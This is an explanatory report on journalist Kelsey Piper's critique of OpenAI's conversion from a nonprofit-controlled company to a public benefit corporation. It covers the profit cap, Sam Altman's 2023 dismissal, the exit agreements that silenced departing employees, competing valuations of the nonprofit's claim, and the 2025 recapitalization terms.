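# Kelsey Piper's critical commentary on OpenAI's for-profit conversion

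## OpenAI's nonprofit and Piper's reporting before the conversion plan

Kelsey Piper is an American journalist who covered OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, for Vox's Future Perfect section. In her talk *Future Perfect*, Piper recounted that Vox launched the section in 2018 to cover major problems from the perspective of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. In her October 2024 Vox article *Inside OpenAI’s multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company*, she argued that OpenAI could not simply declare itself a for-profit company, because the charity that controlled it would have to receive a fair price for what it gave up. Her standard can be used to judge what the charity received when OpenAI completed its conversion a year later.

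Piper studied symbolic systems at Stanford and led the writing team at Triplebyte, a recruiting company, before she joined Vox in September 2018, according to the EA Forum's page *Kelsey Piper*. Her account of what OpenAI owed its charity relies on interviews with nonprofit-law specialists. She contributed six years of her own reporting on the company, including a 2019 interview with two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

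Her employer also had a commercial tie to OpenAI. Vox Media, which owns Vox, announced the deal on 29 May 2024 in *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media*. ChatGPT draws on Vox Media's journalism, with attribution and links back, and Vox Media uses OpenAI's technology in its own consumer and advertising products. Axios reported in *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) that the agreement runs for several years and lets OpenAI train its models on archived articles. Piper's October article discloses the partnership and states that Vox's reporting remains editorially independent. The deal did not visibly soften her criticism, as the article ends by urging action against OpenAI "to the full extent of the law" if the charity sells too cheaply.

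### The charity and the business beneath it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab whose founders included Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and Sam Altman, later its chief executive. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, explained its legal foundations in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In the certificate they filed in Delaware, the founders committed the nonprofit to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and promised that the results would benefit the public. In its registration with California's attorney general, the nonprofit went further, saying it would advance digital intelligence for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Chan Loui regards the Delaware wording as the binding purpose and the Californian wording as closer to an aspiration.

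Much of the appeal of being a charity was having no shareholders. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI did not want to make decisions for shareholders' benefit. The drawback was that it was hard to raise enough money. OpenAI (2024) reports in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, along with computing credits and discounts. By 2019 the company's leaders estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would cost around $10 billion. "We realized that we'd reached the limits of our fundraising ability," Sutskever told Piper that year.

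Their answer was a for-profit controlled by the nonprofit, which *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) described as a hybrid of the two forms. The new business was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners contribute money or work and share the returns. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. Microsoft later invested in an operating company one level further down, where it had a right to a share of profits but no control.

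Several provisions protected the mission from the investors now financing OpenAI. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that put OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, ahead of their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the business at a time, and those who did could not vote on matters where that interest might conflict with the mission, including payouts. Microsoft's rights to profits and technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when that had happened.

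Chan Loui thought a lot of care had gone into these rules, but she also pointed out a weakness. OpenAI counted a director as independent if the director held no equity, so Altman, who ran the company, qualified as independent.

### The profit cap

OpenAI set up the for-profit to raise capital and gave the board control to keep the business on its mission. The profit cap determined who would get the money if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders imagined. In Piper's example, someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $100 million, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that.

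Piper noted that in most circumstances a capped investment differs little from an ordinary one, since very few companies ever return a hundred times what investors put in. Critics made the same point as a complaint in 2019. TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million stake would have to generate $1 billion before the cap took effect. The cap would matter only if AI transformed the economy, and in that case it would send the nonprofit an enormous sum.

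Piper wrote that the hundredfold cap applied to most investors, but OpenAI's 2019 announcement applied it only to the first round. Each later investor would negotiate a separate cap, which the company expected to be lower. This difference affects Piper's later argument. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI said Microsoft was not part of the first round, although Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that Microsoft's cap was also 100 times. In *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Zach Stein-Perlman found that Altman had described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now", apparently for new investors, and that two publications had reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the increase.

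An investor who put in $10 billion could keep up to $1 trillion under a cap of 100 times the investment, or up to $90 billion under a cap of nine times. A cap that grows by 20 percent a year doubles in about four years and passes six times its starting level in ten. Low caps on later investors would therefore have made the nonprofit's claim more valuable than Piper's example implies, but a rising cap would have reduced its value each year.

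Little money had reached the nonprofit by September 2024, according to ABC News' *OpenAI looks to shift away from nonprofit roots*, and Chan Loui found only about $19 million in assets in the nonprofit's own 2022 accounts. It mainly had control of the company and a claim on future profits that might never come.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board used its control on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Its members by then included Sutskever and three outsiders: the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave almost no detail.

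The board's decision to remove Altman lasted four days. Employees threatened to resign en masse, and Microsoft offered to hire them all. Piper accepted that the board had the authority to act but called the execution "shockingly clumsy". She noted that the timing threatened a stock sale in which employees stood to make millions of dollars. Sutskever changed sides, the company rehired Altman on 21 November, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left the board.

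The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for a committee of the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

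Witnesses were blunter at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) covered in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Toner described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and said he had later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman denied being dishonest. The jury did not decide who was right because it found that Musk had sued too late, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

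The nonprofit's board had the formal authority to make its decision but could not uphold it when staff and a large investor opposed it together. Ellen Aprill, a tax-law scholar at Loyola Marymount University, and her co-authors cited the episode in early 2024 as evidence that the board might not be meaningfully in charge.

Altman's dismissal showed investors that the board could throw the company into crisis for reasons unrelated to their returns. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2024) recalled that it had left Microsoft wondering about its $10 billion AI strategy. Piper cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that investors began pressing OpenAI to become a more typical company after the dismissal. In June 2024 Altman said that OpenAI might become a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Holmes, Mascarenhas and Hornstein (2024) reported in *OpenAI CEO Says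 Company Could Become Benefit Corporation* that the change could allow OpenAI to list on the stock market and Altman to take a stake, which some investors wanted him to have.

That autumn's $6.6 billion funding round made the pressure contractual by requiring OpenAI to complete the conversion within two years or return the money. When OpenAI publicly explained the conversion in December 2024, it did not mention the dismissal. The company wrote that investors "need conventional equity" at the scale of capital now required, and that the existing structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do much more than control the business. The need for capital and the investors' unease about the board are compatible motives, since anyone investing billions of dollars had reason to want both an unlimited return and a predictable board.

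### The exit agreements

Between Altman's return and the conversion plan, Piper broke a story about how OpenAI treated people who left. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the company's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Leike's first public statement was just "I resigned", and other former employees were saying nothing.

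On 17 May, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. It barred them for life from criticizing the company, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, this was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit because he doubted that OpenAI would act responsibly as AGI approached, confirmed publicly that he had given up what was likely a huge sum to leave without signing.

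OpenAI replied that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The replies are hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account unless OpenAI had threatened a loss it never imposed, and the threat was enough to keep people quiet. The next day Altman apologized for the provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

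Piper's follow-up in Vox on 22 May, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*, tested that apology against the paperwork.

| Document | What it provided | Signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | The leaver had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep vested equity | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
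| Nondisclosure agreement | The leaver promised silence and received in return only equity already earned | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Incorporation documents of the company holding employees' equity, 10 April 2023 | OpenAI could cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who might sell | Sam Altman |

Two former employees had received termination papers that expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when they asked for more time to find a lawyer. Another former employee declined to sign and hired counsel. OpenAI then stopped warning him that it could cancel his equity and instead told him that he would be excluded from future share sales. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could turn equity into cash only when it arranged a sale. Someone excluded from every sale would have little way to use their equity, but OpenAI could still truthfully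 say it had taken nothing back. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called the threat to reclaim vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Altman's signature makes it harder to believe that he did not know about the clauses, though it does not prove that he had read them. OpenAI did not answer when Piper asked about the contradiction. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, but his name was on a letter that stated it explicitly.

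OpenAI then went further than Altman's apology, promising to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed unless the obligation was mutual. Piper called this "a huge step forward", but she wanted a commitment that OpenAI would never bar anyone from share sales for criticizing it or declining to sign. A spokesperson had said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as others, and that the company did not expect this to change.

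Neither article discusses the conversion or the price of the nonprofit's assets, but both are relevant to Piper's later argument because they raise the question of whether outsiders could trust OpenAI's assurances. In the first article, she wrote that the nonprofit's control "was supposed to increase accountability", and observed that the board had been able to fire Altman but not to keep him out. The employees who knew most about the company risked their savings if they spoke out. When OpenAI's leaders promised five months later that the nonprofit would receive full value, Piper had already seen signed documents that undercut one of their public statements, and she asked for transparency and legal enforcement.

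## Piper's October 2024 argument about a fair price

Piper published her article in the second half of October 2024. She wrote that The Information, a technology news site, had reported "last week" that the nonprofit would get at least a quarter of the new company. Matt Levine cited the same report in his Bloomberg column *Money Stuff* (2024) on 21 October. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion.

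The nonprofit lawyers Piper interviewed described the conversion as something like a sale, in which the nonprofit would transfer its valuable assets to a new for-profit company, continue to exist, and take a large shareholding as payment. Piper found that many people instead thought OpenAI could simply relabel itself a for-profit. Almost all of the bargaining was private, and few reporters were asking about it. Timothy Ogden, an expert on nonprofit law, told her he was "kind of baffled at the lack of curiosity about where the value goes".

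### What a charity may sell

A charity may sell anything it owns, as long as it gets fair market value and keeps using the money for its mission. Piper's example is a piece of land. A charity can sell the land at the market price and spend the proceeds on its work, but selling it far below that price to the director's nephew is a crime, and the state's attorney general or the Internal Revenue Service might well investigate. She applied the same rule to OpenAI, where tens of billions of dollars were at stake.

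The rule exists because US tax law keeps donated money and assets within the charitable sector, as Beaty (2024) explained in the Associated Press report *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*. Usually a converting charity becomes a business and pays the value of its assets to another charity. OpenAI's nonprofit was going to survive, and Beaty said only that "some experts" thought it would still have to receive fair market value for whatever moved to the for-profit. Piper stated this duty without that hedge, and she was probably right to, since Chan Loui agreed the next month when Rob Wiblin, interviewing her for 80,000 Hours, said that nobody was contesting the nonprofit's right to compensation.

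Piper cited Mastercard as a precedent. Banks had founded it as a nonprofit collaboration, and as it became a public company it set up the Mastercard Foundation, which held $47 billion by 2024. The case shows that such a change can produce a very rich charity, but it is weak evidence about what a fair price would be. Unlike a collaboration among banks, which serves its members, OpenAI's nonprofit held its assets for the public. The $47 billion also depends on how Mastercard's shares performed over the many years since, not just on how many the foundation received.

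A closer but less comforting parallel is the American health organizations that went from nonprofit to for-profit and left large foundations behind. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz, who has studied these cases, thinks a couple of those foundations, despite their size, should have received a lot more than they did.

### Intellectual property and control

Because the for-profit expected years of heavy losses, it could not pay tens of billions of dollars in cash, so the plan was to pay in shares. The Information put the nonprofit's stake at 25 percent or more, worth at least $37 billion on paper. Many of the experts Piper consulted thought this was much too low. She wrote that the nonprofit would be giving up intellectual property, control of the for-profit, and all returns above the profit cap.

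It was unclear who owned OpenAI's intellectual property. Piper wrote that the nonprofit owned much of the company's research, that the amount was highly confidential, and that some experts took the $37 billion to be the value of this and other easily measured assets, such as business agreements. But Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* placed the rights to OpenAI's models in the operating company at the bottom of the structure, and Chan Loui said only that the nonprofit seemed to own some. If the operating company held the rights, investors had already counted them in the $157 billion, and charging for them separately would count them twice.

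The $37 billion figure may have had a simpler origin than the experts supposed. The $157 billion valuation minus the $6.6 billion of new money is about $150 billion, and a quarter of that is $37.6 billion. It looks as if someone chose a percentage of the company rather than adding up the value of its assets.

In ordinary takeovers, buyers pay a control premium, an extra amount for shares that let them run the company. Piper put it at "often something like 40 percent", and Wiblin gave a range of 20 to 40 percent. A premium in that range would raise the value of the reported stake from $37 billion to between $44 billion and $52 billion. Half the company plus a 40 percent premium would be worth about $110 billion, so the result depends more on which stake is used than on which premium is applied.

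The ordinary premium is also a doubtful fit. A buyer normally pays it to control the company, and Chan Loui wondered whether anyone would hold a controlling interest in OpenAI once the nonprofit gave up control. Investors wanted to end the nonprofit's control more than they wanted control themselves. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised the AI company Stability AI on a funding round, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors. The terms of OpenAI's funding round also suggest this, since the company would have to return the $6.6 billion with 9 percent interest if it failed to convert in time.

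The lawyers disagreed about whether the nonprofit had to receive anything extra for giving up control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, told Transformer that the law did not require a payment for control on top of the nonprofit's share of the valuation. Chan Loui and Horwitz believed that the nonprofit had to be paid for everything of value it lost, including control. Chan Loui said the nonprofit's own lawyers also wanted a premium, though nobody had settled how to calculate it. In December, according to a news report quoted on the blog New Savanna (2024), Altman and his colleagues had still not put a dollar figure on the loss of control.

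### The returns above the cap

The last asset on Piper's list was the hardest to price, because it would pay almost nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. Altman thought this possible. In 2020 he said OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that events on Earth could ever reach, and that no single group of investors should have it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticized the conversion, later quoted him.

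OpenAI did not issue ordinary shares with a limit attached. Investors held profit participation units, a cross between a stock and a bond according to Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, and these paid out in tiers. Levine set out the tiers in *Money Stuff*, working from a *Wall Street Journal* report:

- Early investors take the first $194 million of profit.
- Microsoft takes 75 percent of the next $17.3 billion, and early investors and employees take the rest.
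- Microsoft then takes 49 percent, employees 41 percent, other investors 8 percent and the nonprofit 2 percent, until the caps are reached.
- The nonprofit takes everything after that.

Levine did not know what the caps were. For illustration, he supposed that Microsoft could earn ten times its $13.75 billion, which would mean the last tier began at about $272 billion of total profit. The table uses his assumption and adds what the nonprofit would receive from the same profits if it simply owned 25 percent of the company. It does not account for dilution from later fundraising or the discount investors apply to distant profits.

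| OpenAI's total lifetime profits | Microsoft, under the tiers | Nonprofit, under the tiers | Nonprofit, with a 25% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $14.2 billion | $50 million | $5 billion |
| $157 billion | $81.3 billion | $2.8 billion | $39 billion |
| $1 trillion | $137.5 billion | $733 billion | $250 billion |
| $10 trillion | $137.5 billion | $9.7 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

Swapping the old claim for a quarter of the company is therefore a good deal for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and a terrible one if it does spectacularly well. On Levine's assumption, the old claim and the quarter stake are worth the same at about $355 billion of lifetime profit. If the last tier began at $1 trillion instead, a figure Chan Loui and Wiblin discussed, the break-even point would be about $1.3 trillion.

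A fair price has to average over these outcomes, and a small chance of a huge profit can account for most of that average. If OpenAI were certain to earn $200 billion, the nonprofit's old claim would be worth $3.7 billion and a 25 percent stake would be worth $50 billion. If OpenAI instead had a 2 percent chance of earning $10 trillion and a 98 percent chance of earning nothing, its expected profit would still be $200 billion and a 25 percent stake would still be worth $50 billion. But the old claim would be worth 0.02 × $9.73 trillion, or about $195 billion, which is nearly all of the expected profit. Wiblin gave a more extreme example, in which a 1 percent chance of earning $100 trillion makes the nonprofit's claim worth roughly $1 trillion.

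Piper relied heavily on a valuation that the AI analyst Zvi Mowshowitz based on this reasoning. "OpenAI's value is mostly in the extreme upside," he wrote, and most future profits would probably go to the nonprofit. He concluded that a fair deal would leave the nonprofit with a majority of the shares, which Piper valued at $80 billion or more. She presumed the shares would be nonvoting.

His conclusion depends less on the odds of success than it seems to. If the chance were 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent, the nonprofit's old claim would fall to about $19 billion, but the company's expected profit would fall with it, and the claim would still be 97 percent of the total. His argument would fail if there were a good chance of a middling result, in which OpenAI earns one or two hundred billion dollars and stays below the caps. Nobody outside the company could rule that out, and the caps were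 also uncertain, since OpenAI had expected to give later investors lower ones.

Investors' behavior gave Mowshowitz some support. Chan Loui pointed out that they would hardly bother to fight a limit they never expected to reach. Levine suggested a more mundane motive. OpenAI would find it hard to sell stock to future shareholders, who would struggle to value what was left over after such an odd set of claims. Both explanations are probably true, but only Chan Loui's implies a high price for the nonprofit.

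### Eighty billion dollars as floor and ceiling

Piper reported a range of $37 billion to $80 billion for what the for-profit would owe the nonprofit. The upper end is about half of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation. Mowshowitz thought that was the least the nonprofit should accept, but Transformer arrived at almost the same figure, $78.5 billion, as a maximum. OpenAI had stated in a tax filing that the nonprofit had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them, and Chan Loui took this to mean that the nonprofit was probably entitled to no more than half of future profits.

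These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Transformer's ceiling applies only if the nonprofit is selling just its right to profits, so it excludes any payment for control. A single percentage also describes the nonprofit's claim poorly, because under Levine's tiers the claim ranges from nothing to nearly everything. Still, the filing is documentary evidence against a majority share, and Piper did not discuss it. Valuation experts told Transformer that they could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, so Piper's range understates the uncertainty.

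It is also unclear what the $157 billion valuation covered. Investors agreed to it after OpenAI had promised to convert, so they may have been pricing a company without profit caps. In that case, it makes sense to divide the whole sum among the owners. If they were pricing only the capped claims that existed at the time, the valuation excluded the nonprofit's share of the extreme outcomes, and half of $157 billion was too little.

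### Who would hold out for a good price

Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, told Piper that any restructuring would ensure the nonprofit "receives full value for its current stake in the OpenAI for-profit". Beaty had printed an identical statement on 12 October. The statement gave no method for calculating full value and left unclear whether the "current stake" included control.

Piper doubted that the board would press the point. She described its members as capable people whom Altman had handpicked not to get in his way. Ogden told her that "we have kind of already seen what's going on with the OpenAI board", and Chan Loui told Transformer that the directors who had tried to protect the nonprofit's purpose were gone. Chan Loui was more positive in her 80,000 Hours interview, saying that the nonprofit had good lawyers of its own, but she would have liked it to have its own valuation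 experts too and knew of none. Goldman Sachs was advising OpenAI as a whole, and Morgan Stanley was advising Microsoft. As Piper noted, neither client had much reason to want the nonprofit to receive a high price, because every share it received was one the others could not have.

Levine's account of the bankers' incentives slightly complicates this. To hold down Microsoft's stake, Goldman would have to argue that OpenAI's profits would be enormous, since Microsoft's percentage shrinks once its returns reach the cap. The same forecast would make the nonprofit's claim enormous too. If a regulator saw both sets of papers, OpenAI could not easily tell Microsoft that it expected trillions and then tell the regulator that the returns above the cap were worth little.

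Altman had the clearest conflict of interest. He sat on the nonprofit's board and ran the business that was buying its assets, and he had not recused himself, according to the report quoted by New Savanna. Taylor confirmed to Beaty that the board had discussed giving Altman equity. The conflict mattered legally as well as ethically. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer at Venable, told Beaty that regulators look mainly at how a board reached its decision and often defer to its judgment if no director stands to gain.

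Piper also had limited faith in her other safeguard, the law. She quoted Horwitz's warning that with "numbers like $150 billion" at stake, "the law has a way of getting weak". Valuing a private company requires judgment, so it is hard to prove that a low price is unlawful. She expected more from California, whose attorney general she considered much less deferential to business than Delaware's. Yet Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had told OpenAI that same month that she wanted to review any change. The IRS was less likely to intervene than Piper suggested. Chan Loui thought the federal government had probably lost little tax, because the for-profit did not seem to have made any money.

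### Her answer to the bait-and-switch charge

Musk was alleging in court that Altman and his associates had drained the nonprofit of its technology and staff to enrich themselves. Piper asked whether this made the conversion a bait and switch, and answered that she was "not inclined to grant him that much".

Piper's answer rested partly on her belief that the founders had been sincere. Private emails from 2015, released through Musk's lawsuits, showed that they thought a research charity was the best way to pursue their mission. When she interviewed Brockman and Sutskever in 2019, they were enthusiastic about the profit cap and saw it as a model for other companies. She did not trust everything Altman said, writing that he was inclined to be "all things to all people", even at the expense of the truth. But she thought OpenAI had got into its predicament by trying to satisfy too many early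 supporters and by failing to foresee how little a board's legal powers would matter once employees had millions of dollars at stake and investors had billions.

Good faith is a defense against an accusation of scheming, but it has no bearing on whether the price is fair. A charity that sells land for too little loses money whatever its directors intended. Piper's evidence of good faith also came mostly from 2015 to 2019, well before the exit agreements she exposed in May 2024.

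She also argued that the nonprofit might be giving up less than it appeared to. Its control was supposed to let it stop the company from putting profit first, but when it tried to use that control in November 2023, it failed. She suggested that a very rich foundation devoted to making AI benefit humanity could be better than an arrangement with "power on paper and none in practice". *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, supports her reading, taking Altman's return as a sign that the company might already have drifted far from its original commitments.

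If the board's control was worthless in practice, it is hard to see why anyone should pay a 40 percent premium for it. One explanation is that a board that cannot steer a company may still be able to throw it into chaos, and investors will pay to remove that risk. But the premium would then measure how much investors gain from removing the nonprofit's control, rather than how much that control was worth to the mission. The board also had powers that the failed dismissal had never tested, such as deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI, which would end Microsoft's rights.

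It was also uncertain whether money could do the job. Wiblin observed that foundations trying to influence AI from outside had found it hard to spend more than a few billion dollars well. The nonprofit would get shares in a company short of cash, so it might not have much to spend for years. Its wealth would also depend on the commercial success of the business it was meant to keep in check.

Piper withheld judgment but said she would call the conversion a bait and switch if OpenAI massively undervalued the nonprofit and it was "shooed away with a quarter of the company" when more careful estimates gave it a majority of the value. An advantage of this test is that it depends on the outcome rather than on Altman's intentions. Its weakness is that it relies on the majority estimate, for which she named only Mowshowitz. She also did not say how she would judge a share in between, such as 35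 or 40 percent.

Piper's test also assumed that the nonprofit would sell its control and need to be paid for it. She wrote that it was "definitely going to give that up" and would end up with either a minority of the shares or shares without votes. The nonprofit ended up with 26 percent of the shares, but it kept control of the company's board through a special class of stock, as Bracy (2026) described in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

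## What the nonprofit received in 2025 and how it compares with her test

OpenAI published its first plan for the conversion in December 2024, two months after Piper's article. As she had expected, the plan would take control away from the nonprofit. The business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff and fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

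The Not For Private Gain coalition pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that this plan would have left the nonprofit with only the powers of a minority shareholder. It would also have ended most state supervision. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities, so they could supervise the business only through the nonprofit's control of it. The plan did not mention the profit caps.

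The reported price was also falling. The October reports had implied $37.5 billion for the nonprofit, but in late January 2025 the *Financial Times* put its likely share at around $30 billion, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. The lower figure was 19 percent of OpenAI's October valuation of $157 billion, but only 9 percent of the $340 billion at which the company was reportedly raising new money. Both percentages were below the quarter that Piper had warned about.

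### Musk's bid

On 10 February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered to buy the nonprofit's assets. Their letter of intent set the price at $97.375 billion in cash and gave OpenAI until 10 May to answer (Mathews 2025, *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline*). Altman refused on the day of the offer and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion.

The bid was still awkward for OpenAI, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems*. OpenAI had to give the nonprofit fair market value, and Musk had just offered more than three times the latest reported price. His offer was also well above $80 billion, the top of Piper's range. Chan Loui thought Musk wanted to push OpenAI up to about $100 billion, so that the conversion would be expensive if it went ahead.

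The bid is imperfect evidence of a fair price, though. Musk was a competitor suing to stop the conversion, and Obsolete interpreted the offer as an attempt to obstruct it. A bidder who expects a refusal can name a high price with little risk of having to pay it. The $97.4 billion would also have bought control, so it is little help in estimating what the claim on profits was worth by itself. The bid was also only 29 percent of the $340 billion valuation, far short of the majority share that Mowshowitz thought fair. In the bid's favor, Musk was offering cash, while OpenAI proposed to pay in shares that the nonprofit could not easily sell.

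Piper covered the offer four days later in Vox's *Why Elon Musk offered to buy the OpenAI nonprofit* (2025). She wrote that the purchase "almost certainly won't happen" but might still have big implications for the company. In August 2025 she left Vox for The Argument, a new magazine whose launch team Semafor described in *The left gets a new publication*. General web searches found nothing by her on the December plan, the May reversal or the final terms. Shayna Korol wrote the piece on the recapitalization for Vox's Future Perfect newsletter.

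### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May, five days before Musk's deadline, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. The business would still become a PBC, with the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would also be a large shareholder. OpenAI's chairman later said the company had made several changes after talks with the two attorneys general.

The announcement also made clear that OpenAI would remove the profit caps. Because the nonprofit would now keep much of its control, OpenAI now mainly had to pay it for giving up the returns above the cap.

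### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025, and Taylor (2025) described the result in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received stock worth about $130 billion, or 26 percent of the company. Microsoft received about 27 percent, which left 47 percent for employees and other investors. All shareholders now held ordinary stock with no limit on returns.

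The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to more shares later if the company does extremely well. OpenAI said the nonprofit would get "significant additional equity" if the share price rose more than tenfold "after 15 years", which Not For Private Gain took to mean within 15 years. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant would deliver. It said the nonprofit was positioned to be the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success, but Microsoft started with more stock, so that depends on the warrant paying out or Microsoft selling.

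Before agreeing not to object, the attorneys general won 20 concessions. The most important ones concern control and safety:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the for-profit's directors. It can also remove them, and so can a two-thirds vote of shareholders, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.
- On safety and security questions, the for-profit's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' returns.
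- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the for-profit's board. Within a year, a second nonprofit director had to stay off it too.
- The for-profit needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell major assets, and the attorneys general get 21 days' notice of any change of control or mission.

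Not For Private Gain called this a substantial improvement on the December plan but a significant downgrade from the old structure, in which the nonprofit managed the business directly. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors could dismiss Altman themselves, but now they would have to work through the for-profit's board, replacing its members if necessary. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, regretted that the nonprofit had not kept the power to hire and fire the chief executive.

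The nonprofit's board also lost its sole power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the new agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel must verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI.

### Piper's criteria applied to the deal

The comparison below is this report's, not Piper's, and applies the criteria from her October 2024 article to terms that OpenAI agreed to a year later.

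Piper had warned against giving the nonprofit only a quarter of the company, and its 26 percent stake is just one percentage point higher. The stake looks far better in dollars, since $130 billion is well above $80 billion, the top of her range.

The dollar comparison is misleading, however, because her range applied to a company valued at $157 billion, and OpenAI was worth about $500 billion by the time of the deal. At the earlier valuation, a 26 percent stake would have been worth $41 billion, near the bottom of her range. Her upper figure represented roughly half the company, a share that would have been worth $250 billion in October 2025.

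Suppose a charity trades its half of a $400,000 house for a quarter of it. If the house doubles in price, the quarter is worth $200,000, as much as the half was worth before. But the charity is $200,000 poorer than if it had kept its half. Similarly, a rise in OpenAI's valuation increases both the value of the nonprofit's stake and whatever it lost by accepting too small a share. The table leaves out the warrant and shows the shortfall under two assumptions about what the nonprofit's old claim was worth.

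| Value of OpenAI | 26% stake | Shortfall if the old claim was worth half the company | Shortfall if it was worth three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $157 billion (October 2024) | $41 billion | $38 billion | $77 billion |
| $340 billion (reported early 2025) | $88 billion | $82 billion | $167 billion |
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $130 billion | $120 billion | $245 billion |
| $1 trillion (possible stock market listing) | $260 billion | $240 billion | $490 billion |

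Part of the rise in valuation may have come from the nonprofit giving up its right to returns above the cap. Investors will pay more for a share with unlimited returns than for a capped one.

The outcome differs most from what Piper expected in how much control the nonprofit kept. The October 2024 reports described discussions of giving the nonprofit a quarter of the company, which was also meant to compensate it for giving up control. In 2025 it received a slightly larger share and kept much of its control, so the price looks better than the one reported in 2024.

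The value of the remaining control depends on who exercises it, and the two boards are nearly identical. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit's board, according to the critical *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). The second director who serves only the nonprofit, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

In the 2025 deal, the nonprofit got roughly the share she warned about, but OpenAI did not send it away. Her description of a bait and switch included both, so the deal only partly fits it. The deal could still have badly underpaid the nonprofit, depending on what its old claim to profits was worth.

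### How much the nonprofit lost

Mowshowitz, whose 2024 valuation Piper had relied on, put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought there was a plausible case for over $500 billion. He reached these figures even while assuming that the new control rights were as strong as the old ones.

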